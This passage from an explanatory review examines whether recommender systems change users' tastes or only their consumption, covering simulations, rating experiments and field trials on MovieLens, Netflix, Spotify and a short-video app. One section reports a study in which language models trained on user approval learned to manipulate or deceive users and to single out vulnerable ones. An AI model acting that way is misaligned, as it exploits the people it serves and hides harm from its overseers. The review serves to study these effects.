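Their model takes as input the lists a user has seen and the items she chose, and estimates the probability of each taste she might now have. The researchers assume a rule for how people choose and use it to turn this estimate into a prediction of her next choice. They train the model to predict the choices recorded in the logs. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they let it produce a list, simulate the user's choice from that list, add both to her history and repeat. The forecasts are more likely to be reliable if the logs come from many different recommenders, since the new one will create histories that are not in the logs.

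Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because nobody can check an estimate against a real person's true tastes. They generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each. The simulation represents tastes as directions on a circle, and users drift towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also choose more consistently. If a list contains one item that perfectly matches a user's taste and one that she neither likes nor dislikes, she picks the match 73% of the time at one point on the circle and 98% of the time at another. A recommender therefore gets more engagement if it moves users towards tastes that make their choices more consistent.

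Carroll and colleagues then trained recommenders with and without a penalty. The penalised systems had to choose items that equally suited the user's current tastes, her initial tastes and the tastes she would have developed under random recommendations. The researchers call changes under random recommendations "natural". The scores below add up how well the chosen items suited each set of tastes.

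| Recommender | Tastes it produced | Initial tastes | "Natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system without a penalty scored highest on engagement, the usual measure, at 7.49. But the same items scored −0.08 when judged by people's initial tastes, so people would, on average, have been indifferent to them at the start. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28 and the score by initial tastes rose to 6.21, so the recommendations suited people's initial tastes better than their current ones.

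The short-term system also moved people away from their initial tastes, but by less. Removing the incentive to plan ahead is therefore not enough to prevent changes of taste.

The penalised systems did well partly because they were trained to raise the same scores used to compare them in the table. The results show that a designer can trade engagement for stability, but not that users are better off. The long-term system also lost about 30% of its engagement in the trade. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it could matter to a company.

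Those figures come from training with access to the simulated users' true behaviour, whereas a real platform would have to use the model learned from logs. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-term systems with the learned model, the penalty still worked, raising the true score by initial tastes from −1.24 to 5.61. But the learned model overestimated the worst system, the unpenalised one in the table, scoring it at 1.28 by initial tastes when the true figure was −0.08. It still ranked the penalised system higher, which is enough to choose between the two but not to certify that either is safe.

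Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed the simulation to reward changing users' tastes. On a platform where people with every taste were equally easy to satisfy, a system that optimizes for the long term would gain less from changing anyone's tastes.

### What would count as a natural change

As in Rossi and colleagues' model, random recommendations changed tastes in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues. They moved people away from the area that the engagement-driven systems moved them towards, and towards another part of the circle. A penalty for leaving the "natural" path therefore also encourages a change in tastes. The path also depends on the catalogue. If four fifths of the videos on a platform are celebrity gossip, random recommendations are mostly gossip, and a system could be penalised for showing less of it.

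Carroll and colleagues had a better baseline in mind, namely how tastes would develop if people knew about all the available options and could choose freely among them. They use random recommendations because nobody can collect data on such people. That is a reasonable practical choice, but calling this baseline "natural" makes it sound more authoritative than it is.

Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a related difficulty for recommenders designed to ignore their own influence on users. Suppose a user becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the platform. A recommender tied to a model of her old tastes would serve her poorly, because it would keep showing her very little politics. To avoid this, the designer has to distinguish changes that the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway, and nobody has a general method for doing that.

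Krueger and colleagues prefer removing the incentive to change people to rewarding a system for keeping them the same. This approach needs no baseline and leaves people free to change their minds when they hear a good argument. Their method moves each copy of the recommender between separate groups of users, so that a copy that makes one group more predictable doesn't benefit from doing so. It worked in two very simple tests but failed in the news simulation. Even if it had worked, it would not have prevented the accidental changes that short-term systems cause.

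### Chatbots trained on approval

The same incentive can arise in a chatbot that learns from its users' reactions. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models to earn approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned approval. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

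Average results could easily hide this. If manipulation raised approval among the vulnerable 2% of users from 50% to 100%, overall approval would rise by only one percentage point. A company would have to look at those users separately to notice a problem.

In one respect, this is stronger evidence of an incentive than the earlier simulations, because the system being trained is a real language model and has far more ways to influence someone than a choice of three news sources. But its users are still simulated, and their approval is an outcome rather than a taste. A flattered user may press thumbs-up without liking or believing anything different, so a model can learn to win approval through an outcome loop alone.

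## Laboratory experiments and purpose-built platforms

Experiments let researchers control recommendations and observe how real people respond, rather than specifying the responses themselves as they do in a simulation. If they assign the recommendations at random, they can attribute differences between groups to what each group saw, which ordinary platform data rarely allow.

### Predicted ratings and the ratings people give

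Many recommender systems show users a predicted rating, such as 4.5 stars, and later ask them to rate the item themselves. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) tested whether the prediction influences the user's rating. The researchers asked users of MovieLens, a film-recommendation site their group had created, to re-rate films they had already rated. Some of the "predictions" shown were one point above or below the user's earlier rating. Users who saw no prediction mostly repeated their old ratings, but altered predictions shifted ratings in the same direction. Some users even switched between positive and negative ratings, according to innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad*.

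The users were also less satisfied with the system when its predictions were inaccurate, which suggests that they kept some sense of their own taste even as they reported a taste closer to the prediction.

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, showed people something new, because someone who saw a film years ago may treat a predicted rating as a reminder of how much they liked it. In the first of three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. Most of them also saw a predicted rating of 1.5 or 4.5, which was presented as personal but was actually random. Some saw it before the episode, some saw it afterwards, and others saw it beforehand with a warning that the system was at an early stage of development.

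| When people saw the prediction | Average rating after a prediction of 1.5 | Average rating after a prediction of 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, with a warning | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave an average rating of 3.22. The gap of 0.70 is about 0.7 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect by the usual convention. With the warning, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so people weren't simply moving their ratings towards any number they saw.

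The timing helps show whether the prediction changed people's taste or only their rating. If a high prediction made the episode more enjoyable to watch, it should have affected ratings more when people saw it before the episode than after. The researchers found no significant difference and inferred that the prediction acts when people decide on a rating. That looks like an outcome effect, in which the same experience leads to a different rating. With about 30 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on enjoyment.

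Adomavicius and colleagues describe what changed as a "constructed preference", one that people form when asked for it. On this view, viewers may have had no settled opinion of the episode that the rating could misreport. But a rating given minutes after watching can't show whether they would choose a second episode the following week, as a lasting change of taste would imply.

The other two experiments used a working recommender system and shifted its predictions up or down. Among 197 people who watched television shows, ratings differed by 0.52 points between those who saw a prediction 1.5 points too high and those who saw one 1.5 points too low. Among 61 people who rated jokes, each point added to a prediction raised the rating by about 0.35 points, and the effect was roughly linear.

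An effect of this size slows the correction of errors but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a system predicts 4.5 for jokes that Ana would otherwise rate 3. She gives the first one about 3.5. If the system uses each rating as its prediction for the next joke, she rates the second about 3.2 and the third about 3.1. The system also looks more accurate than it is, because its first error appears to be 1 point when it was 1.5. This fits a warning from Cosley's group that a recommender would take longer than expected to recover from fake ratings.

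A platform can't simply subtract the effect from ratings afterwards. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the shift in the predictions and the change in a person's ratings ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across people, so a correction that suited the average user would be wrong for many others. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) calls such corrections "very problematic" and recommends preventing the bias when ratings are collected.

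Changing how a system displays its predicted rating reduces the prediction's effect on users' own ratings but doesn't remove it. *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (Adomavicius et al., 2019) compared seven displays, and the gap in ratings between people who saw high and low predictions ranged from 0.45 points with a binary display to 0.80 with a precise number. A binary display gives people no number to copy, so part of the effect must come from something else, perhaps trust in the system's judgement. Hiding the prediction until the user has rated the item seems a better solution.

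### Paying more for the same song

Whether people will offer more money is a stronger test of a recommendation's influence than whether they will give a higher rating, which costs them nothing. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* describes three experiments in which people named a price for digital songs. The participants were 169 college students, according to the researchers' summary in a magazine article that Low (2018) reposted. In the first experiment, they saw random star ratings that they believed were based on their past preferences. Each extra star raised the price they would pay by 12–17% according to that summary, or by 10–15% according to the Carlson School of Management, where some of the researchers work.

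In the third experiment, participants had to listen to a sample of each song immediately before naming a price, and the ratings still affected what they offered. The ratings therefore did more than make up for not having heard a song. The effect is also harder to explain as a quirk of the rating scale, because participants responded in money rather than stars.

However, the price people offer is still an outcome, and an immediate effect on it can't establish that the ratings made them like the songs more. If the ratings had done so, people should also offer more a week later with no rating on the screen.

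### The same songs in eight separate markets

Each of these experiments studied people one at a time. When people's choices affect what others see, chance can have a much larger effect.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) demonstrated this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided everyone else at random among eight "worlds", in which people also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with zero downloads and developed separately.

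Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, with popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less popular. Unpredictability, the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, was also higher with social influence. If a song got 5% of downloads in one world and 2% in another, that pair would contribute three percentage points to the average. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over the page. That list was a very simple recommender system, since it gave the most prominent place to the songs people had already chosen most.

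The song "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th in the independent group, but first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another. If we measure quality by success in the independent group, it still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

Random assignment gave the worlds similar mixes of tastes, so different tastes can't explain why their charts diverged. The charts could also diverge without anyone's taste changing. Each person visited once, and the download counts, a form of stored state, carried over from one visitor to the next. A company that saw only one world might conclude that the public loved "Lockdown", even though the same public could have produced many other charts.

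In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts partway through, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, which suggests that many didn't much like the songs the false chart led them to.

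These effects depend on how easy it is to explore. In another online music market, participants spent real money and had plenty of time to listen before buying. Star ratings, download counts and recommendations did not influence them. Sales became unequal only after the researchers made exploring slightly harder. People may follow the crowd largely to save effort. If so, a better search page could weaken the feedback loop without any change to the recommender.

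When people have different tastes, early luck can also decide whose tastes a market serves. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants' earnings depended on finding products that suited them. Ratings raised earnings when products had the same ranking for everyone. When a product's value depended on the type of consumer, average ratings did not change overall earnings but shifted them towards the type that early ratings happened to favour. Because the experimenters set each product's value to each participant, the evidence about taste in this outcome loop is unusually clear.

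### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Political opinions are a harder case because people already have views. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that resembled YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. They ran four experiments, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage, with 8,883 participants in the United States.

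In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about their opinions and returned about a week later to watch videos. Liberals and conservatives started with an assigned video from their own side, and moderates with one from a randomly chosen side. Participants then chose each following video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. For one group, two recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched and two opposed it, while for the other group three agreed and one opposed. People had to watch at least 30 seconds of each video, and the average session lasted 23 minutes. They answered the opinion questions again immediately afterwards.

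The slanted recommendations changed what people chose. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos fell by 12 percentage points, and among liberals it rose by 6. Someone picking at random would have shifted by about 12 points because more videos from one side were on offer, so the change in viewing can be explained without a change in taste. Participants did prefer their own side, choosing its videos 4 to 5 points more often than random picking would predict. But they may have found it hard to act on that preference, because they could only partly tell a video's politics from its thumbnail, title and other details on the screen.

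Slanted recommendations also changed how long some moderates spent watching. In one experiment, slanted recommendations that followed a liberal video increased viewing time by 7.3 minutes. In another, those that followed a conservative video reduced it by 4.9 minutes.

Opinions hardly changed. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and most differences in opinion between people shown slanted recommendations and those shown balanced ones were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who began with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. Neither result appeared in the second experiment, which covered the same issue with a different pool of participants.

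The lack of consistent effects is informative because the experiments were large enough to detect fairly small ones. Liu and colleagues calculate that the smallest shift each of the first three could reliably detect was between 0.02 and 0.04. If 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question, the shift would be 0.04. The questions could also detect persuasion, since the assigned first video did move moderates' opinions when slanted recommendations followed it.

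The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. The researchers did not find this pattern in their data on YouTube's real recommendations, so they created it themselves. They assigned each participant a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The increasingly extreme sequence had no detectable extra effect on opinions, though which side the videos took had a modest effect on moderates.

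These results count against the claim that YouTube's recommendations quickly radicalise most people who see them. They don't rule out effects that build up over months or years, or large effects on a few susceptible people, which would barely change the average. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and add that opinions on less familiar issues may be easier to change. The recommendations they tested also ignored each viewer's history, whereas a real platform could learn which videos influence a particular person.

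### Users who know that the system is learning

Participants on a copy of YouTube had little reason to care what the site inferred from their clicks, whereas people on a real platform may choose what to click partly to influence their future recommendations.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people adapt their behavior to how they think a recommender works in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they had built. They told some participants that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. Part of that difference could come from participants trying to do what the experimenters wanted, but the researchers also varied participants' incentives and concluded that this was not the main explanation. In a later survey,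 nearly half of the participants said they behaved strategically on real platforms. Some said they ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't be shown too much of it.

Participants acted on their taste in music differently depending on what the researchers told them about the algorithm, though the taste itself presumably stayed the same. A strategic user responds both to what is on her screen and to the recommendations she expects later. Suppose Ana likes baking videos but skips one because she fears that a single click will fill her feed with them. The platform treats the skip as a lack of interest and shows her fewer baking videos.

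The corrections for exposure don't fix this, because Ana did see the video. A click model would treat her skip as evidence that she found it irrelevant, and inverse propensity weighting would count it as a real response. Showing videos in random order wouldn't help either, as long as she believed the system was learning from her. Her clicks in a private mode that the system visibly doesn't learn from might reflect her taste more closely. Comparing her clicks in the two modes would give a rough measure of how strategic she is, although people may also watch different things when they think nobody is keeping a record.

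Strategic behaviour also makes it harder to interpret how users respond to some of a platform's announcements. If a company says that likes will count for more and likes then rise, users may have changed how they use the button without any change in their tastes.

### From one session to many

Controlled experiments let researchers separate the effect of recommendations from people's existing preferences, which they can't do by observation alone. On YouTube, people who watch conservative videos are often conservative already, so it's hard to tell from their opinions what effect the videos had. Liu and colleagues could give similar people different recommendations, make the slant stronger than YouTube's, and measure opinions separately from choices. In Music Lab, the researchers could also restart the market, which no company can do with its real customers.

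A short session gives much less information about a feedback loop, because a loop works by repetition. Suppose each session of slanted videos moved someone's opinion by 0.01, too little for any of Liu and colleagues' experiments to detect reliably. If these shifts lasted and added up, 20 sessions would move the person by 0.2, a large change. If 30% of the accumulated shift faded between sessions, the total would never exceed about 0.03. The first session would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to repeat the exposure, then measure opinions again after a period without it.

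Longer sessions and larger samples are hard to arrange. Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting enough people for 23 minutes of viewing, even from two large survey companies, and suggest that effects smaller than those they could detect may never be measurable under controlled conditions. Experiments on live political feeds can last for weeks, but researchers have less control over what each person sees.

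## Field experiments on what people consume

Live platforms can provide the large samples and long exposure that are hard to arrange in a laboratory. A company can give randomly chosen users different recommendations for weeks while they use the service as usual, then compare what they watch, hear or buy. But the company mostly records these outcomes rather than users' tastes.

### Showing people a film and telling them about it

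People use MovieLens to find and rate films, but they watch the films elsewhere. For each participant, Aridor and colleagues took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into groups of three with similar predictions. In each group, they randomly chose one film that the site could recommend, one that it could only ask about in a survey, and one control that it neither recommended nor asked about. The experiment ran for about six months in 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 people.

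Each day participants visited, the site showed them the titles and posters of ten films. It asked what rating they expected to give each film they had not seen and how sure they were. The site then displayed eight recommendations, each with a predicted rating.

The clearest comparison covers groups in which the site had recommended or asked about at least one film. Participants watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the survey films and 3.2% of the films the site could recommend. These figures use the stricter of two measures, which is meant to exclude films people had seen long before. If every new rating counts as a viewing, the figure for the survey films rises to 2.3%, probably because the survey prompted people to rate films they had seen earlier.

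Drawing attention to a film therefore added about 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it added another 1.8. Aridor and colleagues attribute most of the second increase to information, since a recommendation tells people they would probably enjoy the film. In a later version of the work, Aridor and colleagues (2026) report that this effect was strongest among less experienced users.

But the recommendations also differed from the survey in other ways. A recommended film could stay on the home page over several visits, and users could click on it to read a synopsis or watch the trailer, which the survey did not allow. Recommending a film raised the chance that someone opened its details page by 4.5 points, from a base of 1.2%, while asking about it had no effect. Some of the 1.8 points may therefore come from repetition and convenience.

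The survey answers give only modest support for the role of beliefs. People were more likely to watch films they expected to like and felt sure about. But on average, a recommendation did not significantly change how sure they were or bring their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. It affected these beliefs only when people were very unsure to begin with. For the least certain, the estimates imply that expectations moved about 0.06 points closer to the prediction on a five-point scale and uncertainty fell by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Based on the relationship between beliefs and viewing in the data, changes of that size would raise the chance of watching by only about 0.1 percentage points.

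This calculation probably understates the role of beliefs, because people who were persuaded to watch a film could no longer say what they expected of it. Suppose recommendations persuaded someone to watch two films in a hundred and didn't change their beliefs about the other 98. The average change in beliefs about unseen films would then be close to zero, even if information explained every extra viewing.

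The experiment randomises films within each person, so everyone has films in all three sets and differences between people can't explain the result. It measures what a recommendation does for a particular film, which is the first link of an outcome loop, but it would miss most of a general change in taste. If the recommendations gave Ana a new taste for horror, for example, she would also watch more horror films from the control set, and the difference between the sets would not reflect that increase.

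Aridor and colleagues looked for effects on similar films. Users were more certain about films that resembled ones they had watched, but the researchers found no such pattern for films that resembled ones the site had only recommended. This is a correlation and concerns certainty rather than liking, but it suggests that a recommendation has wider effects mainly when the user watches the film.

Researchers can ask people about their beliefs outside a short experiment, but it is hard to get enough answers. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) uses answers to questions that appeared in a row on the site's home page for more than a year. The researchers soon cut the monthly pool of films from roughly 10,000 to 1,100 because few people responded, and they warn that those who answer may differ from those who don't. Such data can distinguish people who avoid a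 film because they expect to dislike it from people who don't know whether they would like it, while a click log has no entry for either group.

### How much people would have watched anyway

About 80% of viewing on Netflix comes from recommendations, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026). Recommendations don't cause all of that viewing, because the system recommends titles to people who are likely to want them, and many would have found those titles anyway.

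Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimate how much of the difference this explains. They fitted a model of daily choices to data on two million US users and about 7,000 titles. They then compared the chance that a user watches a title the system has recommended to her with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. The model divides the gap between the two into three parts:

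- Selection accounts for 51.3%. The system picks people who were more likely to watch the title in the first place.
- Exposure accounts for 6.8%. This is the effect that recommending the title would have on an average user.
- Targeting accounts for 41.9%. This is the additional effect of a recommendation on the people the system picks, who respond to it more strongly than an average user would.

Exposure accounts for a small share of the gap even though recommending a title to an average user triples her chance of watching it. Suppose that chance is 0.1% without a recommendation and 0.3% with one. If those 0.2 points are 6.8% of the gap, the whole gap is about 2.9 points. The people the system picks would watch the title 1.6% of the time without a recommendation and 3.0% of the time with one. The recommendation therefore not quite doubles their viewing, but comparing 3.0% with 0.1% would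 make it look like a 30-fold increase.

The model also estimates that engagement would fall by 16% if recommendations were random, by 12% if they were based on popularity, and by 4% if they came from matrix factorisation, the method Netflix used about ten years earlier. So although most viewing comes from recommendations, much of it would still happen with a far worse recommender.

These figures come from a model, not random assignment. Zielnicki and colleagues assume that once they account for what the system knows about the user, the title and the user's viewing history, the remaining differences in its recommendations are as good as random. They also ran a randomised experiment that made some categories of title more prominent for some users and less prominent for others, but they used it only to check the model. The model's predictions of how viewers would move between titles correlated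 at 0.86 with the experimental results. That is good evidence for its predictions about modest changes, but replacing the whole recommender is a much larger change.

In the model, a user's preferences can change with each title she watches. These changes may not measure changes in taste, because of Heckman's problem of separating the effects of past choices from differences between users that were there all along. Zielnicki and colleagues say they are more interested in how preferences evolve than in making that separation. Their results therefore show that recommendations affect viewing, but not whether they affect taste.

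### Whether recommendations concentrate consumption

If recommendations can double a title's viewing, they can also change which titles become popular. In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) studied this through a randomised experiment with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products at a large North American online retailer. They compared shoppers who saw no recommendations with shoppers who saw products that similar customers had viewed or bought.

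Recommendations made sales more concentrated across a wide range of product categories. The effect was larger when the system learned from purchases than when it learned from views. Niche products sold more, but popular products gained even more, so the niche products' share of sales fell. Individuals could still buy a wider variety of products, but similar people tended to discover the same new ones. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) had already shown in a model that each person's purchases can become more varied while overall sales become more concentrated.

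An experiment on Spotify, a music and podcast service, produced nearly the reverse. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz and colleagues (2020) showed one group the podcasts most popular among people of similar age and background, and another group personalised podcast recommendations based on the music they had listened to. Personalisation increased podcast listening. It also made each person's podcast listening less varied, while making the combined listening of all users more varied.

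The difference between the two experiments makes sense given what each group would otherwise have seen. Suppose ten Spotify users each have a different hobby. If all ten get the same popular podcasts about news, comedy and crime, each user hears three kinds, and so does the group as a whole. If each instead gets podcasts only about their own hobby, each user hears one kind and the group hears ten. The retailer's customers would otherwise have seen no recommendations, so the system drew them towards products that many others had already chosen.

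Holtz and colleagues also found effects in parts of the Spotify app that the experiment did not directly change, and suggest that personalised recommendations can affect what people choose to listen to on their own. A new taste for a subject would have this effect, but so would having followed a podcast or learned that it exists through a recommendation. Listening outside the recommended list is therefore better evidence of a wider effect than of a change in taste.

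The largest of these experiments, reported by Aridor and colleagues, tested the effect of improving an already good recommender on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one randomly chosen group kept the system as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released. The changes included new ways of training the ranking model and new weights for actions such as plays and thumbs-up ratings. None was meant to promote titles of any particular popularity.

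The researchers called the top 5% of titles by plays "superstars", the bottom 50% the "long tail" and everything between them the "middle tail". The improved system recommended fewer superstars and more middle-tail titles, and viewing moved in the same direction. The long tail hardly changed. Concentration, measured by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. The index is the sum of the titles' squared shares, so it is 0.10 if ten titles each have 10% of plays and about 0.33 if one has 55% and the other nine have 5% each.

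Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a simple model. When a system has little information about a user's interest in less popular titles, it recommends a popular one. As it gets better at interpreting the data, it can identify more of the people who would prefer something else. Middle-tail titles gain most because they have enough viewers to learn from, while superstars are already recommended to the right people and long-tail titles still produce too little data. But this result is partly built into the model, which assumes that improvements help most with middle-tail titles. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence for the shift than for this explanation of it.

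Improving a recommender can reduce concentration even if introducing one increases it. Suppose the top titles would have 40% of viewing without recommendations, 55% with a crude recommender and 50% with a better one. An experiment like the retailer's would show that recommendations concentrate viewing, while one like Netflix's would show that better recommendations spread it out. The effect depends on the comparison, so neither result shows whether recommenders in general concentrate consumption.

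The improvements also increased viewing slightly. Hours watched rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2%. Positive thumbs ratings rose by only 0.57%, so users gave fewer of them per title. The recommendations may have led people to titles they liked less, but the drop could also have occurred because people tend to finish and praise fewer of their later choices, and the improved system led them to make more choices. When the researchers tried to allow for this, they could not tell whether the new titles were better or worse matches than the old ones.

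### A campaign to send people to bed

The experiments on Netflix, Spotify and the retailer mostly measured consumption while the groups were receiving different recommendations. Luo and colleagues' sleep-reminder experiment is especially relevant to whether recommendations change tastes, because they followed users for eight weeks after they stopped treating the groups differently.

The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. The platform assigned 10% of registered users to the treatment group, and the researchers analysed 100,000 people from that group and 100,000 from the rest. Twenty-eight celebrities had recorded the bedtime reminders, most of which were under 30 seconds long.

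The late-night boost added a fixed amount to the reminder videos' scores for treated users, which made a reminder more likely to reach the feed but did not guarantee it. The system stopped adding this amount once a reminder had appeared in a user's feed, so the campaign boosted at most one video per user. A typical feed contains about 400 videos a day.

Reminders were seen by 18.5% of treated users and 2.3% of the control group. The increases of 14.75% in late-night use and 2.18% in total use are intention-to-treat effects, which compare everyone in the two groups, whether or not they saw a reminder. If the campaign affected people only by showing them a reminder, the whole increase must come from the roughly 16% of users who saw one because of the boost, and their late-night use would have risen by about 93%. That would be a surprisingly large response to one short video, and Luo and colleagues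 acknowledge that the effects look unusually large for such a small change.

The increase in late-night use lasted longer than the increase in total use. Late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the first week after the campaign and 3.6% higher in the eighth. Total use was between 0.8% and 1.0% higher for six weeks, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level only in weeks three to five. It was no longer distinguishable from zero in weeks seven and eight.

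The treated group still behaved differently after the reminders had stopped and everyone was using the same ranking rules again. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the system's learned profile of each user, although a change of taste would also be a natural explanation of these figures on their own. They use a model to show how a brief campaign could change that profile when weeks of ordinary use had not.

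Suppose Farah's interest in celebrity videos is θ = 0.6, but the system's estimate is m₀ = 0.2. After collecting new data, its estimate becomes

m = (1 − ω)m₀ + ωθ

where ω is the weight of the new data. Because the system rarely shows Farah celebrity videos, ω is small in ordinary use. If it is 0.1, the estimate rises only to 0.24. In the model, changing the recommendations has a cost, so the system ignores small revisions. If it ignores anything below 0.1, Farah's feed stays the same. Now suppose the campaign shows her a celebrity video and she responds strongly, which raises ω to 0.5. The estimate rises to 0.4, the revision is large enough to act on, and her feed contains more celebrity videos after the campaign. Her taste is 0.6 throughout.

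This is an outcome loop that reduces an error in the profile. But nobody outside the company can observe m₀ or the threshold for acting on a revision, so Luo and colleagues had to look for indirect signs that the profiles had changed.

### A new taste, a later bedtime or a better profile

The main sign is a lasting change in the mix of videos in people's feeds. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations for treated users than for the control group, anime a 2.5% larger share, sports a 1.3% larger share and books a 2.4% smaller share. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment tended to gain the most, as one would expect if the system had updated its estimate of what these users liked.

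The feed could have changed because people's tastes changed and the system responded. To test this, Luo and colleagues looked at how often people watched the videos that the system recommended. If the reminders had worked like advertisements for celebrities, this rate should have risen most for celebrity videos and similar categories. It rose in almost every category, with no clear relation to how closely the category was tied to celebrities. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations grew by only 0.6% after the campaign, from about 2.03% of the feed to 2.04%. These results make a new taste for celebrities an unlikely explanation.

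The small change in celebrity videos also fits poorly with the researchers' own account. They argue that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content, yet games and anime gained much more than celebrity videos did. They attribute this to the system learning about broader interests and getting better at choosing videos within each category. That may be right, but people who had simply become keener on short videos would also watch more of what they were shown in every category. The researchers say they can't fully rule this out.

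A later bedtime is another possible explanation. Someone who stays up watching videos for a week may keep doing so for several more, and the effect was largest and lasted longest for late-night use. Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation because it would lead people to repeat what they already watched, whereas the feed changed across many categories. But the system uses the time of day to score videos, and people may prefer games and anime at 2 a.m. and books at noon. If so, more late-night use would change the average mix of videos even if the system had learned nothing new about anyone. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour of the night would help test this.

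Treated users spent no more time on live broadcasts, which are on the same app but outside the short-video recommender. This counts against the explanations that they were staying up later or had grown fonder of the app in general, since either might have led them to watch more broadcasts too. It is probably the best evidence for the researchers' account, although someone could develop a habit of scrolling through short videos at night without wanting to watch a live broadcast.

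Another test in the paper provides much weaker evidence. The account predicts the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system's predictions for them would be least certain. The researchers divided users into five equal groups, from those who had seen the least celebrity content to those who had seen the most. During the campaign, the celebrity share of recommendations rose by 1.1% in the second group, 1.7% in the third, and 0.6% or less in the others. This fits the prediction, but none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

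Some of the other results may also be less certain than they look. The daily analyses count each day as a separate observation, and their standard errors do not seem to account for how similar one person's days are. When the researchers used one observation per person per week, the effect on total use during the campaign fell from about 13 times its standard error to about five times, which is still strong evidence of an increase. But the small changes in the mix of videos come from daily data, and Luo and colleagues do not report a weekly analysis of them.

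The evidence against a new taste for celebrities is fairly good, but the evidence against a habit of watching late at night is weaker. A change in the recommender's learned profile of users seems the most likely single explanation, though it could well act alongside habit. Giving some treated users a fresh profile after the campaign would separate the effects of profile and habit much more directly.

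Even if the system did learn something true, it learned which videos keep people watching. Luo and colleagues describe this as discovering users' existing preferences, but someone who would rather be asleep may keep watching despite having little desire to. The experiment did not record whether people were glad to have stayed up.

### What the experiments establish

| Experiment | What differed at random | Effect on consumption | Closest measure of taste |
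|---|---|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues, MovieLens | Which films the site could recommend to each person | People watched 3.2% of films the site could recommend and 1.4% of films it only asked about | Expected ratings of unseen films |
| Lee and Hosanagar, online retailer | Whether shoppers saw recommendations, and of which kind | Sales became more concentrated | Views and purchases |
| Holtz and colleagues, Spotify | Personalised or popular podcasts | More listening, less varied for each person and more varied overall | Listening elsewhere in the app |
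| Aridor and colleagues, Netflix | Updated or frozen recommender | Viewing rose slightly and became less concentrated | Thumbs ratings and time spent on each title |
| Luo and colleagues, short videos | A boost to one sleep reminder | Late-night use rose, and was still higher eight weeks later | Share of recommended videos that people watched |

The best-established result is that recommendations change what people consume, whether films, products, podcasts or short videos. Random assignment rules out the possibility that the system merely predicted what people would have chosen anyway. This change in consumption is the first step in an outcome loop. The effects on concentration are also well supported for each platform, but they depend on what the recommender replaced.

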